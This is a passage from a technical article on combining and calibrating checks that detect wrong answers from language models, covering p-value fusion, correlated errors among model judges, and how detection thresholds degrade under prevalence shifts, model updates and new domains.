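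*Polysemantic Dropout* (2025) describes other rules for merging p-values under any dependence, based on the smallest p-value, the largest or various averages, each multiplied by a suitable constant. The simplest is to abstain when the smallest p-value is at most α/K. For three scores this limit is 0.033, so the rule is more sensitive than Li and colleagues' rule when only one score is extreme, and less sensitive when all three are moderately high.

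So far, the bound α holds only on average over calibration sets. To make it hold for the operator's own set with high probability, Li and colleagues divide every limit by a further factor, 1 + ε, and require a large enough calibration set. With five scores, 1,000 calibration questions, α = 10% and 95% confidence, 1 + ε must be about 4.2, which shrinks each limit to less than a quarter of its previous value. With seven scores, no value of ε meets the requirement. Li and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks are often too small to meet the theoretical requirements in full.

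### What the combined test detected

Li and colleagues compared the combined test with seven single scores, all computed from 20 sampled answers per question. Five are versions of semantic entropy, one measures how similar the samples are in meaning, and one measures how many words they share. Each cell of the table gives detection rates at a measured false alarm rate of 10%, first for the combined test, then for the best and the worst single score.

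| Questions | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 76%, 72%, 42% | 72%, 70%, 36% | 75%, 69%, 37% | 77%, 72%, 41% |
| CoQA | 75%, 72%, 39% | 76%, 74%, 37% | 74%, 72%, 37% | 76%, 75%, 42% |
| TriviaQA | 86%, 85%, 30% | 87%, 86%, 0% | 87%, 87%, 58% | 90%, 89%, 60% |

The combined test performed best in all 12 settings, but its lead over the best single score ranged from almost nothing to 5.6 percentage points. Its main benefit is that the operator does not need to know in advance which score is best. A plain average of the scores offers much of this benefit. On HaluEval, it was within 0.3 points of the combined test for two of the models and 2 to 3 points behind for the others. These figures compare the methods at the same measured false alarm rate. An operator who applied the stricter limits needed for the guarantee would detect fewer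 errors.

The test did worse where several scores were poor. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, it detected 44% of errors for Llama 3.2 3B, compared with 64% for shared words alone. Correct solutions often use different steps, which the entropy scores count as disagreement. On CoQA with Qwen3-4B, it detected 41%, compared with 58% for shared words. One entropy score detected 1%, when chance would give 10%. The Chair-Varshney rule would give such a score almost no weight, or even a negative one, but it needs graded wrong answers to set the weights. Li and colleagues calibrate on right answers only and treat all scores alike, so each useless score tightens the limits for the useful ones.

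The models in the study have at most about 16 billion parameters, and all were released in 2023 or 2024 except Qwen3-4B, which was released in 2025. The results therefore provide little evidence about the models people use now, particularly those that write long answers.

The labels are another weakness. Li and colleagues counted a sampled answer as right if its ROUGE-L overlap with the reference answer exceeded 0.3. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. If the reference answer is "The treaty was signed in 1848", the wrong answer "The treaty was signed in 1884" shares five of its six words and would pass, while a correct paraphrase could fail. The method also labels questions instead of single answers. In most of the tests, a question counted as an error unless at least 18 of its 20 samples passed. This rule makes a question likely to count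 as an error when its samples disagree, which favours scores that measure disagreement.

Li and colleagues repeated the test with Llama 3.1 8B as the grader. On CoQA, the share of its own answers counted as errors rose from 63% to 84%, so the two graders disagreed on at least a fifth of them. On HaluEval, the detection rate of the shared-words check fell from 65% to 22% for Llama 2 and from 41% to zero for DeepSeek. The combined test's detection rate stayed high, at 75% to 78% for all four models. This makes its advantage more credible, but the false alarm bound still covers only answers that the chosen grader accepts.

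Testing the many claims in a long reply also raises the chance of a false alarm. If 20 independent claims are all correct and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. *GridAnchor* (2026), a verifier for AI agents that manage energy systems, computes a p-value for each of the m claims in the agents' messages and sorts them. It finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most q × i/m and flags the i claims with the smallest p-values. For independent claims, this keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged claims at or below q. It does not limit the chance of flagging a wholly correct message as tightly as testing each message would, so an operator should measure that rate separately.

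### What to measure first

The Chair-Varshney rule needs each check's detection and false alarm rates, the prevalence of errors, and the loss assigned to each outcome. *Adaptive decision fusion for unequiprobable sources* notes that the rates are not readily available in practice, even for sensors. To estimate them for a verification pipeline, an operator has to run every check on the same graded answers from the intended use, including both right and wrong ones.

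Weights estimated from small samples are unreliable. With 100 right answers, a measured false alarm rate of 10% has a 95% margin of about 6 percentage points. The weight of an alarm from the retrieval check above could then be between 1.6 and 3.0, even if the check's detection rate were known exactly. With 500 right answers, the range narrows to about 1.8 to 2.4. *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* (2026) also warns that weights learned from very few labelled examples are likely to be inaccurate. With only a few dozen graded answers, giving checks of similar quality equal votes is probably safer.

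The operator should measure each check's rates from the verdicts the fusion program receives. If a parser misreads 5% of the retrieval check's verdicts in each direction, its effective rates become 0.77 and 0.14, and an alarm adds 1.70 instead of 2.08. The rates may also differ between kinds of question. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) describes a system that discards poor verifiers and fits separate weights for easier and harder questions.

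If the checks are conditionally independent, an operator can estimate their rates without grading any answers. The covariance between the alarms of checks i and j is π(1 − π)(Dᵢ − Fᵢ)(Dⱼ − Fⱼ), where π is the error prevalence. For the three checks above, the covariances are 0.0735 (retrieval and second model), 0.0441 (retrieval and consistency) and 0.0315 (second model and consistency). Multiplying the two that involve retrieval and dividing by the third gives 0.1029, which equals π(1 − π)(D − F)² for the retrieval check. If π = 0.3, then D − F = 0.7. Since the retrieval check raises an alarm on 31% of all answers, D = 0.8 and F = 0.1. To estimate the prevalence as well, the operator also needs to know how often all three checks raise an alarm together.

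Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, used a published method of this kind with real verifiers to pick the best of several sampled answers. Its weights are calculated on the assumption that all the verifiers are conditionally independent, and they did worse than an unweighted combination in 7 of 10 settings. Lee and colleagues attribute this to verifiers that tend to make the same mistakes.

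## When the checks share the same errors

The Chair-Varshney weights are correct only if the checks are conditionally independent, which they aren't when they make the same mistakes. Two language models trained on much the same text may both give the same false date. If the second model then checks the first one's answer, it does not flag the error, and the fusion program treats the lack of a flag as new evidence that the answer is right.

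### What correlation does to a vote

Suppose the three identical checks from before, each with a detection rate of 0.8 and a false alarm rate of 0.1, give one shared verdict on 40% of answers, as a single check would, and independent verdicts on the rest. Any two checks then have a correlation of 0.4, both among wrong answers and among right ones. The table compares this case with full independence and full dependence when 30% of answers are wrong.

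| Correlation | Detection rate (two alarms required) | False alarm rate | Share wrong among answers that pass all three checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 3% | 0.5% |
| 0.4 | 86% | 6% | 4.4% |
| 1 | 80% | 10% | 8.7% |

At a correlation of 0.4, the vote still beats a single check, but by a smaller margin. The correlation does the most harm when the checks agree. An operator who assumed the checks were independent would expect one in 200 answers that pass all three to be wrong, but the true rate is about one in 23.

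### Correlation terms of every order

Kam, Zhu and Gray (1992), in *Optimal data fusion of correlated local decisions in multiple sensor detection systems*, extended the independent rule to correlated verdicts. They start from the probability that a pattern of alarms and silences would have under independence and multiply it by a correction. Veeramachaneni and Osadciw, in a 2007 paper on correlated sensors, write the correction as

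1 + Σ rᵢⱼyᵢyⱼ + Σ rᵢⱼₖyᵢyⱼyₖ + …,

with a term for every pair, every triple and every larger group of checks. Here yᵢ is the verdict of check i (1 for an alarm, 0 for silence) minus its average, divided by its standard deviation. Each coefficient r is the average of the matching product of y's. Wrong answers and right answers have separate coefficients, so there are two corrections, and the fusion centre adds the logarithm of their ratio to the Chair-Varshney sum. If all the coefficients are zero, the sum stays as it was.

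For two checks with the rates above and a correlation of 0.4, an alarm taken alone adds 2.08. Two alarms would add 4.16 if the checks were independent, but the correction lowers this to 2.73, so the second alarm adds only 0.65. Two silences add −2.10 instead of −3.01. If the checks disagree, the two corrections are equal and cancel, so the sum stays at 0.58.

The difficulty is the number of coefficients. N checks have 2^N − N − 1 coefficients for wrong answers and the same number for right ones, for a total of 8 with three checks and 1,004 with nine. The high-order coefficients also depend on very rare patterns. Suppose an operator has 500 graded right answers and nine checks, each with a false alarm rate of 0.1. A single right answer that sets off three of the checks changes their three-way coefficient by about 0.05, while one that sets off all nine changes the nine-way coefficient by 39.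 *Fusing Dependent Decisions for Hypothesis Testing With Heterogeneous Sensors* (Iyengar, Niu and Varshney, 2012) points out that Kam and colleagues took the joint distribution of the sensors' measurements as completely known.

Veeramachaneni and Osadciw note that engineers can often ignore the higher-order terms, but doing so can cause serious errors when the checks are strongly correlated. If three checks have false alarm rates of 0.1 and pairwise correlations of 0.6, using only the pair terms gives a probability of about −1% that one particular check alone raises an alarm on a right answer.

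### Why separate thresholds stop being optimal

Correlation also affects what each sensor should report. When the measurements are conditionally independent, the best report comes from comparing the sensor's own likelihood ratio with a threshold. Nguyen, Alpcan and Başar state in *Distributed Hypothesis Testing with a Fusion Center* that this is not always true when the measurements are dependent.

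Suppose sensor A measures an echo plus noise, and sensor B measures the same noise without the echo. B's reading is equally likely with or without a target, so its likelihood ratio is always 1, and a threshold on that ratio would produce the same report every time. But a report from B that the noise is high would help the fusion centre, because it makes a strong reading from A weaker evidence of a target. If B raised an alarm for high noise, that alarm would count against a target, which no rule based on counting alarms allows.

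Nguyen and colleagues also prove that each sensor's own rates do not in general determine the error rate of the fused decision. Two verification pipelines can therefore perform differently even if their checks have identical detection and false alarm rates. Iyengar and colleagues describe finding the best design for dependent measurements as NP-complete, which means that no fast general method is known.

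### The effective number of votes

A rougher measure needs only one number, the mean correlation r between the errors of different voters. If k voters each have an error variance of v and every pair has correlation r, the variance of their average is (v/k) × (1 + (k − 1)r). For n independent voters it would be v/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes,

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

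Leslie Kish used this formula for survey samples in which people from the same neighbourhood give similar answers. At a correlation of 0.4, three voters count as 1.7 independent ones. As k grows, n approaches 1/r, so at that correlation no number of voters counts as more than 2.5. The formula describes how much averaging reduces variance, so it does not directly predict a panel's accuracy.

### Nine models worth two votes

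In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The main task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli drew 1,000 items from each of three datasets, MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI (where the model picks one of two hypotheses). Each item had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as the right answer. A fourth test used RewardBench, where the model picks the better of two replies.

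Kohli estimated what independent voters would achieve by measuring how often each model confused each pair of labels at three levels of difficulty, then simulating nine votes drawn separately at those rates.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Majority vote, accuracy | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
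| Best single model | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Expected if independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, all nine models were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors were independent, we would expect all nine to be wrong on less than one item. The models all chose the same label for 319 items, and that label was right 90.9% of the time. Independent voters who all agreed would have been right about 99.98% of the time.

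From these counts, a system that gave the panel's answer only when all nine models agreed would answer 32% of the MNLI items, with a selective risk of 9.1%. It would withhold 251 of the panel's 280 errors but also 430 of its 720 correct answers, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.0.

Other ways of combining the models' votes helped little. Weighting each model by its accuracy raised accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 72.2%. The Dawid-Skene method, which estimates each voter's error rates from the votes without graded answers, lowered it to 70.7%. Its best result was on AlphaNLI, where it closed 10.5% of the gap to the accuracy predicted for independent errors. Weights based on the correlations between models closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority vote on AlphaNLI. Dropping a model often worked better than reweighting. Six of the nine possible removals raised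 accuracy on MNLI, and removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised it by 1.3 points.

Choosing models from different companies did not restore independence either. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.60. On average, the correlation was only 0.05 higher for pairs from the same family than for pairs from different families. Asking the models to reason before answering raised the mean correlation to 0.456, or 1.94 effective votes.

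Some of these shared errors may occur because the models read the labels differently from people. When all nine models were wrong, "contradiction" accounted for 51% of their wrong labels, although it was the right label for only 16.5% of items. Ambiguous items are unlikely to explain most of the correlation, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli's simulation also measures difficulty by how much people disagreed, so errors on items that are easy for people but hard for every model count as dependence, although they affect an operator relying on the vote in the same way whatever their cause.

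### Models choose the same wrong answers

Correlation measures how often models fail together. When one model checks another by answering the question itself, it also matters whether they give the same wrong answer, because the check raises an alarm only if their answers differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' multiple-choice answers on two public leaderboards. On Helm, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong options at random. On HuggingFace, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

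Random choice is a low baseline for agreement, because test writers include tempting wrong options that people would also tend to choose. But Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even after accounting for company and size. They also scored each model against another model's answers instead of the correct ones. This inflated the scores of models weaker than the one supplying the answers, because wrong answers they shared counted as right.

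Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, found the same pattern in newer models. They tested 15 models, without internet access, on 305 four-option legal questions. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

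At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but fifteen independent random guesses among four options would include the right answer 98.7% of the time. Manrique and colleagues are therefore too generous when they interpret the 98.4% as a sign that the group has the answer but no vote can recover it. The test itself also caused a few of the shared failures, because two of the ten hardest questions required a document that the models had not received, and a third had a flawed answer option.

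### Sampling one model many times

Repeated answers from one model are the extreme case of correlated votes. Suppose the model gets question x wrong with probability qₓ each time it answers, and let q be the average of qₓ over all questions. The correlation between the errors of two samples is the variance of qₓ divided by q(1 − q). If the model always gives the same answer to a given question, qₓ is 0 or 1 on every question, so the correlation is 1 and any number of samples counts as only one vote.

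In a hypothetical set of 1,000 questions, a model always answers 700 correctly, always gives the same wrong answer to 200, and splits evenly between a right and a wrong answer on the remaining 100. It is wrong 25% of the time, the correlation between errors on the same question is 0.87, and 20 samples are equivalent to 1.15 independent votes. Semantic entropy, which measures how widely the meanings of the samples vary, is about 0.69 on the last 100 questions and zero on the rest. If the system abstains on those 100, it withholds 50 of the 250 wrong answers and 50 of the 750 right ones. Selective risk falls only from 25% to 22%, and drawing 2,000 samples instead of 20 would not lower it further, because the other 200 wrong answers are the same in every sample.

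Phillips and colleagues tried to catch such consistent errors by combining semantic entropy with the output of their trained probe. They set the weights with a logistic regression fitted to 700 questions and tested the combination on 150 others. The table shows AUROC on TriviaQA.

| | Semantic entropy | Probe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 |
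| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 |

Adding the probe to entropy helped most for Qwen, the model with the clearest blind spot, but did worse than entropy alone for Llama and Ministral. Averaged over the four models, adding the probe raised AUROC from 0.83 to 0.84 on TriviaQA but lowered it from 0.76 to 0.74 on biomedical questions and from 0.70 to 0.69 on medical exam questions. One likely reason for the drops is that Phillips and colleagues fitted the combination's weights on the same questions they used to train the probe. The probe looks more accurate on those questions than on new ones, so it probably received too much weight.

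The results are somewhat better at the safe end of the score range. E-AURC, which penalizes errors with low scores most heavily, improved in seven of the 12 model-dataset combinations, while AUROC improved in five. For Ministral on biomedical questions, E-AURC improved from 0.132 to 0.114 even though AUROC fell. With 150 test questions per model, many of these differences are within the margin of error, so an operator should add a probe only after testing it on the model in use.

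### Accuracy against diversity

If two checks have miss rates M₁ and M₂ and their misses have correlation r, the share of wrong answers that both miss is

M₁M₂ + r√(M₁(1 − M₁)M₂(1 − M₂)).

A more accurate pair of checks can share fewer misses than a pair whose errors are less correlated. If two checks each miss 20% of wrong answers and their misses have a correlation of 0.2, 7.2% of wrong answers get past both. If each misses 10% and the correlation is 0.5, 5.5% get past both.

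*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applied this formula to 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. The models judged whether fixed claims were true, and a pair shared an error when both models accepted the same false claim. With one type of probe reading the models' activations, pairs from different families had a lower error correlation than pairs from the same family (0.26 compared with 0.36). But the share of false claims that both accepted was only slightly lower (8.9% compared with 9.8%), and with another type of probe it was higher (8.9% compared with 8.4%). The share varied much more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, so testing a particular pair is more informative than knowing who made the models.

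Some shared errors can be detected without graded answers. Gorbett and colleagues paired each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. The fraction of such cases is a lower bound on shared error, but it leaves out every case in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims both models accepted were false, but contradictions alone could prove only 2% to 11%.

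They also trained a detector on both models' activations to find shared errors among the claims that both had accepted. Its AUROC was 0.82 on data like its training data and between 0.64 and 0.66 on unseen datasets. Using only the better model's activations worked slightly better than using both. Probes trained to tell true claims from false ones reached 0.90 on data like their training data. This suggests improving one good check before adding a second.

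### Replies and the evidence for them

A panel can still be useful when nobody knows which model is best. Kohli cites work by Verga and colleagues in which panels beat the average single judge, and the new results show the same pattern. The nine models averaged 67.5% on MNLI, and their vote scored 72.0%. The 15 models averaged 0.75 on Colombian law, and their vote scored 0.84, which placed fifth. Finding the best model requires graded questions, so an operator who has none may reasonably prefer the vote.

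Another approach is to model the dependence. Engineers often use a copula, a function that combines the sensors' individual distributions into a joint one, so that each sensor's behavior can be modeled separately from the dependence between sensors. In *Fusion of Correlated Decisions Using Regular Vine Copulas*, Zhang, Theagarajan and colleagues (2018) build the joint distribution of many sensors from copulas for pairs of sensors, and note that fitting it requires enough data. For language models, Kohli reports that CARE, a method that models correlations between judges, cut aggregation error by up to 25% in its developers' tests. If it cut the panel's 28% error rate on MNLI by as much, accuracy would rise to 79%, still far below 94%. Kohli argues that CARE faces the same limit as the other methods but did not test it on the nine models.

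The most promising response to shared errors is to use checks that draw on different evidence, such as retrieved documents, a calculation or a formal proof checker. A calculator, for example, should be no more likely to fail on questions where a model recalls a false fact than on other questions. But if the same model writes the search query or sets up the calculation, it may misunderstand the question in the same way, and the check will repeat its error.

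A check that is built differently can still make the same errors if it reads the same text. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared three language models with two "decision models", which return probabilities over a fixed set of answers and write no text. All graded the same essays, dialogues and other texts against written criteria. When the decision model Jev was wrong and most confident, the language models repeated its verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent. For Perplexity's Decider, the other decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Passing a decision model's uncertain cases to a language model gained at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even with the threshold chosen in hindsight. Some of the shared errors may arise because the models read the criteria more strictly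 than the human raters did, and the Decider is itself a retrained language model.

None of these experiments tested retrieval, calculation or proof checking. Manrique and colleagues recommend basing legal answers on authoritative sources, but all their models answered from memory. They cite a study in which commercial legal research tools in the United States gave wrong answers 17% to 33% of the time despite retrieving documents. An operator cannot tell from error rates like these how often the tools fail on the same questions as a model without retrieval.

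Operators can measure how often their own checks miss the same errors by using a few hundred answers already graded as wrong. If two checks each miss 20% of wrong answers and their misses are independent, about 12 out of 300 wrong answers should get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.4, about 31 should.

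## Where language model errors stop behaving like stationary noise

Radar noise is not stationary either, because rain and waves come and go. A CFAR detector still works because the noise changes mostly in scale, and the detector can estimate the new scale from the neighbouring cells at the moment of the decision.

For a language model, the closest thing to a CFAR repair is to use the scores of newly collected right answers to reset the threshold so that the false alarm rate returns to its limit. The old threshold still works well if nothing has changed. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), which lets a model give up partway through its reasoning, set thresholds on one random half of a dataset and applied them to the other half. The abstention rate was on average within 1.2 percentage points of its target for every model and dataset.

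Whether the repair helps depends on what has changed. The share of questions the model gets wrong can rise or fall, the scores of right and wrong answers can shift together, the score can stop separating right from wrong answers, or the errors can change in response to the system itself. The table shows the first three changes for the two normal distributions used earlier, with means 1.5 apart, an error prevalence of 30% and a threshold of 1.28. The last column shows the results after the threshold is reset using fresh right answers, for a false alarm rate of 10%.

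| Change | False alarm rate | Miss rate | Share withheld | Selective risk | Selective risk after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 41% | 25% | 16.5% | 16.5% |
| Error prevalence rises to 60% | 10% | 41% | 39% | 41% | 41% |
| All scores rise by 0.5 | 22% | 24% | 38% | 11.5% | 16.5% |
| All scores fall by 0.5 | 4% | 61% | 14% | 21% | 16.5% |
| d′ falls from 1.5 to 0.5 | 10% | 78% | 14% | 27% | 27% |

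The repair fully corrects a shift but not the other two changes. Without grades, an operator can't tell which change has occurred. A rise in prevalence and a rise in all scores both bring the share of withheld answers to just under 40%, but 41% of the answers users see are wrong in one case and 11.5% in the other. Radar avoids this ambiguity because targets are rare, so a rise in reference-cell power almost certainly means the noise has risen.

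Copying CFAR more literally, by setting the threshold from ungraded scores, can do harm. Suppose the operator raises the threshold until the system again withholds 25% of answers. This adjustment is exactly right after a shift, but after a rise in prevalence to 60%, it moves the threshold to 1.79 and raises selective risk from 41% to 49%.

### When the model is wrong more often

When prevalence changes, the ROC curve stays the same and selective risk changes according to the conversion formula. Prevalence can differ widely between subjects. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six detection methods on four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, using 50 questions from each of three datasets. The models got 2.5% of answers wrong on ARC-Challenge (school science), 74% on Natural Questions (real search queries) and 93% on TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). With the false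 alarm and miss rates in the first row of the table, selective risk on these datasets would be 1%, 57% and 86%.

The lowest of these figures is doubtful. It comes from five errors in 200 answers, and models this small usually get far more of these questions wrong. In experiments by Salem and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B had to abstain on about 30% of science questions to stay within a 10% error limit. Cherif's automatic grading may have been too lenient here. Even without this figure, the gap between the other two datasets and an ordinary benchmark is large enough to support the argument.

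Cherif also set thresholds on one dataset, applied them to the others, and scored the results with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate.

| Threshold set on | F1 on ARC-Challenge | F1 on Natural Questions | F1 on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Natural Questions | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| No threshold, withhold everything | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

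Cherif concludes that each domain needs its own threshold. That is good advice, but the table is weak support for it because the F1 scores mostly reflect how often the models were wrong. The last row, calculated from the error rates alone, shows that withholding every answer would have scored higher than the chosen thresholds on two of the datasets. F1 also changes with the error rate even when the detector performs the same. A detector with a 10% false alarm rate and a 59% detection rate on every dataset would score 0.21, 0.72 and 0.74.

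*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) gives a cleaner example. In its detector, a separate model reads the source text, the question and the finished answer, and a linear classifier estimates from that model's activations whether the source supports the answer. On test answers from six language models, 35% of which contained unsupported statements, the detector had an F1 of 0.76 at the default threshold of 0.5. On the answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, only about 10% of which contained unsupported statements, F1 was 0.40. If precision and detection rate were both 0.76 in the full test, lower prevalence alone would have reduced F1 to about 0.52. The rest of the fall probably means that the score also separated supported from unsupported answers less well for those two models.

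When prevalence changes, the operator should recalculate the threshold from the Bayes rule. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the best threshold in the two-normal example is 0.58 at a prevalence of 30%, 2.46 at 2.5% and −0.68 at 74%. At 93% it is −1.71, and the system would withhold 96% of its right answers. The operator should probably not offer the service for such questions.

Estimating the new prevalence of errors requires grading a random sample of answers, including those the system withheld. With 100 graded answers, an estimate of 30% has a 95% margin of error of about 9 percentage points. The model's average confidence is a poor substitute for grading. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across answers grouped by confidence. Gemma 3 4B got 14% of GSM8K's mathematics problems and 47%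 of TriviaQA's questions wrong, with calibration errors of 0.12 and 0.41. If the model was overconfident in every group, its average confidence was about 98% on GSM8K and 94% on TriviaQA, even though its error rate was more than three times as high on TriviaQA.

### When all the scores shift

A shift in the scores is the change that most resembles rain. If every score rises by 0.5, the false alarm rate goes from 10% to 22%. Recalibrating on fresh right answers moves the threshold to 1.78, which restores the old rates exactly. If every score falls by 0.5 because the model has become more confident, the false alarm rate drops from 10% to 4%, but the miss rate rises from 41% to 61%. Anyone who tracks only needless abstentions would mistake this for an improvement.

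Further training often moves confidence in this second direction. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the training objectives. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to predict example answers, and the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs in the data. Reinforcement learning instead makes any answer with an above-average reward more probable, and repeated updates can push that probability close to 1 even if the reward was only slightly above average. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, widens the gap between their probabilities regardless of how probable each should be.

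Several experiments fit this account. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that confidence rises and overconfidence gets worse during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), models rewarded only for correct answers ended up the most overconfident. Rewards based on the Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, left Qwen 2.5 3B well calibrated, and the trend was similar for Qwen 3 4B and a small Gemma 4. The drift therefore depends on what the developer rewards, which an operator who buys access to a model usually can't find out.

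The prompt can also shift scores. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites work by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues in which assistant models were significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. A program that asks a model to check an answer would need a new threshold if its prompt changed the answer's stated source.

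Real training rarely produces a pure shift, though. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 4B, which had already gone through reinforcement learning, on example answers from seven tasks. Average calibration error fell from 0.163 to 0.034. AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.879, which a shift can't cause, so the score had also become better at ranking answers. More reinforcement learning or DPO on the same data made confidence less reliable. The training data covered the same seven tasks as the test, including questions about whether an answer was correct, so the gain could well be smaller on other subjects.

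### After a model update

When a developer replaces a model, the score distributions, the error prevalence and the answers can all change at once. *ConformalGuard* (2026), which applies conformal p-values to phishing classifiers, sets out a procedure in which the developer freezes the updated scorer, collects a fresh set of legitimate cases, scores them, recomputes the ranks, and only then deploys. The scorer is frozen first because the guarantee requires a score that was fixed before calibration. For a question-answering system, someone must also grade the new model's answers to the old calibration questions, since they may differ from the previous model's.

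An operator can first check how much has changed. *RADE* (2026) proposes running the old and new versions on a fixed set of requests and counting how often the outcome differs, for example when one version answers and the other abstains. If the outcome differs on 60 of 1,000 requests, the statistic is 0.06. Computing it requires no grading, but it misses every case in which both versions answer and the new answer is wrong.

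It is harder to predict which answers an update will make wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested signals such as likelihood drift, the change in how probable an answer is under the two versions. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, likelihood drift scored 0.80 for the update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 but 0.59 for the update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3. On another set, it scored 0.52 for the update from Llama 3 to 3.1, barely better than guessing. A rule learned from one update therefore can't be relied on for the next.

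Even a change in how a model is loaded can make a classifier perform worse. Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally ran their reading model at a different numerical precision than they had used when training the classifier. AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16, although the model and the answers were the same.

### When the score stops separating right from wrong

If d′ falls from 1.5 to 0.5 because wrong answers now score lower, AUROC falls from 0.86 to 0.64. Right answers score as before, so the threshold stays at 1.28 and the false alarm rate stays at 10%. The miss rate rises from 41% to 78%, but monitoring only the false alarm rate would not reveal this. Of the answers users now see, 27% are wrong, only slightly below the 30% they would see with no detector.

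An operator who instead held the miss rate at 41% would at least notice the change, because the false alarm rate would jump to 39%. Neither choice restores the old performance. To return selective risk to 16.5%, the system would have to withhold 78% of its right answers, leaving it answering only 18% of all questions.

A CFAR radar also gives no sign that it is detecting fewer targets when they become weaker. But engineers can calculate how an aircraft's echo weakens with distance, and they know the range beyond which the radar is unreliable. There is no such formula for how well a language model's score will work on a new subject, so it has to be tested.

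Some of those tests are discouraging. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) took detectors that read a model's internal activations, trained them on RAGTruth, a dataset of answers based on supplied documents, and tested them on SQuAD, which has questions about Wikipedia passages. For Llama 2 7B, the AUROC of a plain linear classifier fell from 0.80 to 0.51, and that of ReDeEP, the leading method at the time, fell from 0.73 to 0.52.

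Much of the original performance had come from hallucinations being more common in some RAGTruth tasks than in others. When Llama 2 7B turned structured data into text, 86% of its answers contained hallucinations, compared with 52% for question answering and 46% for summaries. A rule that flags every data-to-text answer and nothing else had an AUROC of 0.71 without using the content of the answers. ReDeEP scored 0.40, 0.64 and 0.58 within the three tasks. A detector can therefore look sensitive because it recognises the type of question, which doesn't help when all the questions are of one type.

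Earlier work had found that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons predict its hallucinations on general-knowledge questions. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) tested whether classifiers trained on such neurons in one domain work in others. They used six domains, including law, finance and computer code, and five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The average AUROC was 0.783 in the domain a classifier was trained on and 0.563 in a different one. If the classifier scores for correct and wrong answers were normally distributed with equal spread, these values would mean detecting 43% and 15% of errors at a false alarm rate of 10%. Transfer between law and science was better, with an AUROC of about 0.7 in both directions.

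Some classifiers did much worse than chance when transferred to another domain. For Nemotron-Mini 4B, a classifier trained on code had an AUROC of 0.21 on moral judgments, so it would mostly have withheld right answers, and changing the threshold would not fix this. Vaddi and Vaddi suspect that neurons that signal errors in one domain signal right answers in another. Alternatively, because several of the tasks have only two or three permitted answers, a classifier may learn which answer a model gives too often. Some test sets were also small, with as few as 26 questions.

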